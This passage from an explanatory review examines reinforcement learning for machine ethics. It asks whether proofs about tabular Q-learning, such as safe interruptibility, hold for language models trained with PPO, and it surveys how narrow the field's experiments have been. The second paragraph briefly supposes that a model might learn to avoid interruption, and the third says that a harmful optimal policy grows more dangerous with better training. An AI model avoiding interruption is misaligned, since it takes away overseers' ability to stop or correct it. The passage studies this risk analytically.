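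These results can apply even to a language model trained by reinforcement learning. If the text has a maximum length, treating the text so far as the state and the next word as the action gives a finite MDP, though one far too large to compute an ethical weight from its convex hull. The state contains the whole conversation, so a reward can depend on a promise the model made earlier. The reward still can't express a requirement to treat two users alike in separate conversations, because neither state includes the other conversation.

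Results about tabular Q-learning do not automatically carry over to other learning algorithms. These results include the 1992 theorem, the convergence proofs for lexicographic and filtered Q-learning, and safe interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong write that it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and give policy-search methods as an example. Tennant and colleagues used one such method, PPO, to train their language model on moral rewards. The proof for Q-learning therefore gives no assurance that a model trained with PPO won't learn to avoid interruption.

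A theorem about the optimal policy is also reassuring only to the extent that training gets close to that policy. If the optimal policy is harmful, better training increases the danger, and an agent that has not yet found the tunnel is harmless only because it is a poor optimiser.

### What the experiments cover

Where proofs don't apply, designers have to rely on experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 and got 605 results. They report narrowing these down to 62 papers in the introduction, but to 48 in a diagram caption. They sorted 35 papers by the part of the algorithm that researchers had changed, and 22 changed the reward. They counted 28 papers with experiments and only 6 with mathematical proofs.

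Very few research teams tested their methods in the same settings. The Public Civility Game appears in four of the papers, but all four come from one team. Vishwanath and colleagues found that only one family of examples had become popular, which involves several agents sharing resources fairly. Researchers also generally compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethics, rather than with a rival method. This can show that an ethical reward has some effect, but it can't help a designer choose between a reward, a ranking and a filter.

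Many of the settings were small grids with forbidden squares, which Vishwanath and colleagues often found hard to distinguish from ordinary safety problems. They describe only two as moderately sophisticated simulations, one of a smart power grid and one of a financial market. Their review doesn't name any ethical learning agent in regular use. More recent experiments, such as those with Craftax and the simulated drones, also used games and simulations, where the agents' mistakes during training did not injure anyone.
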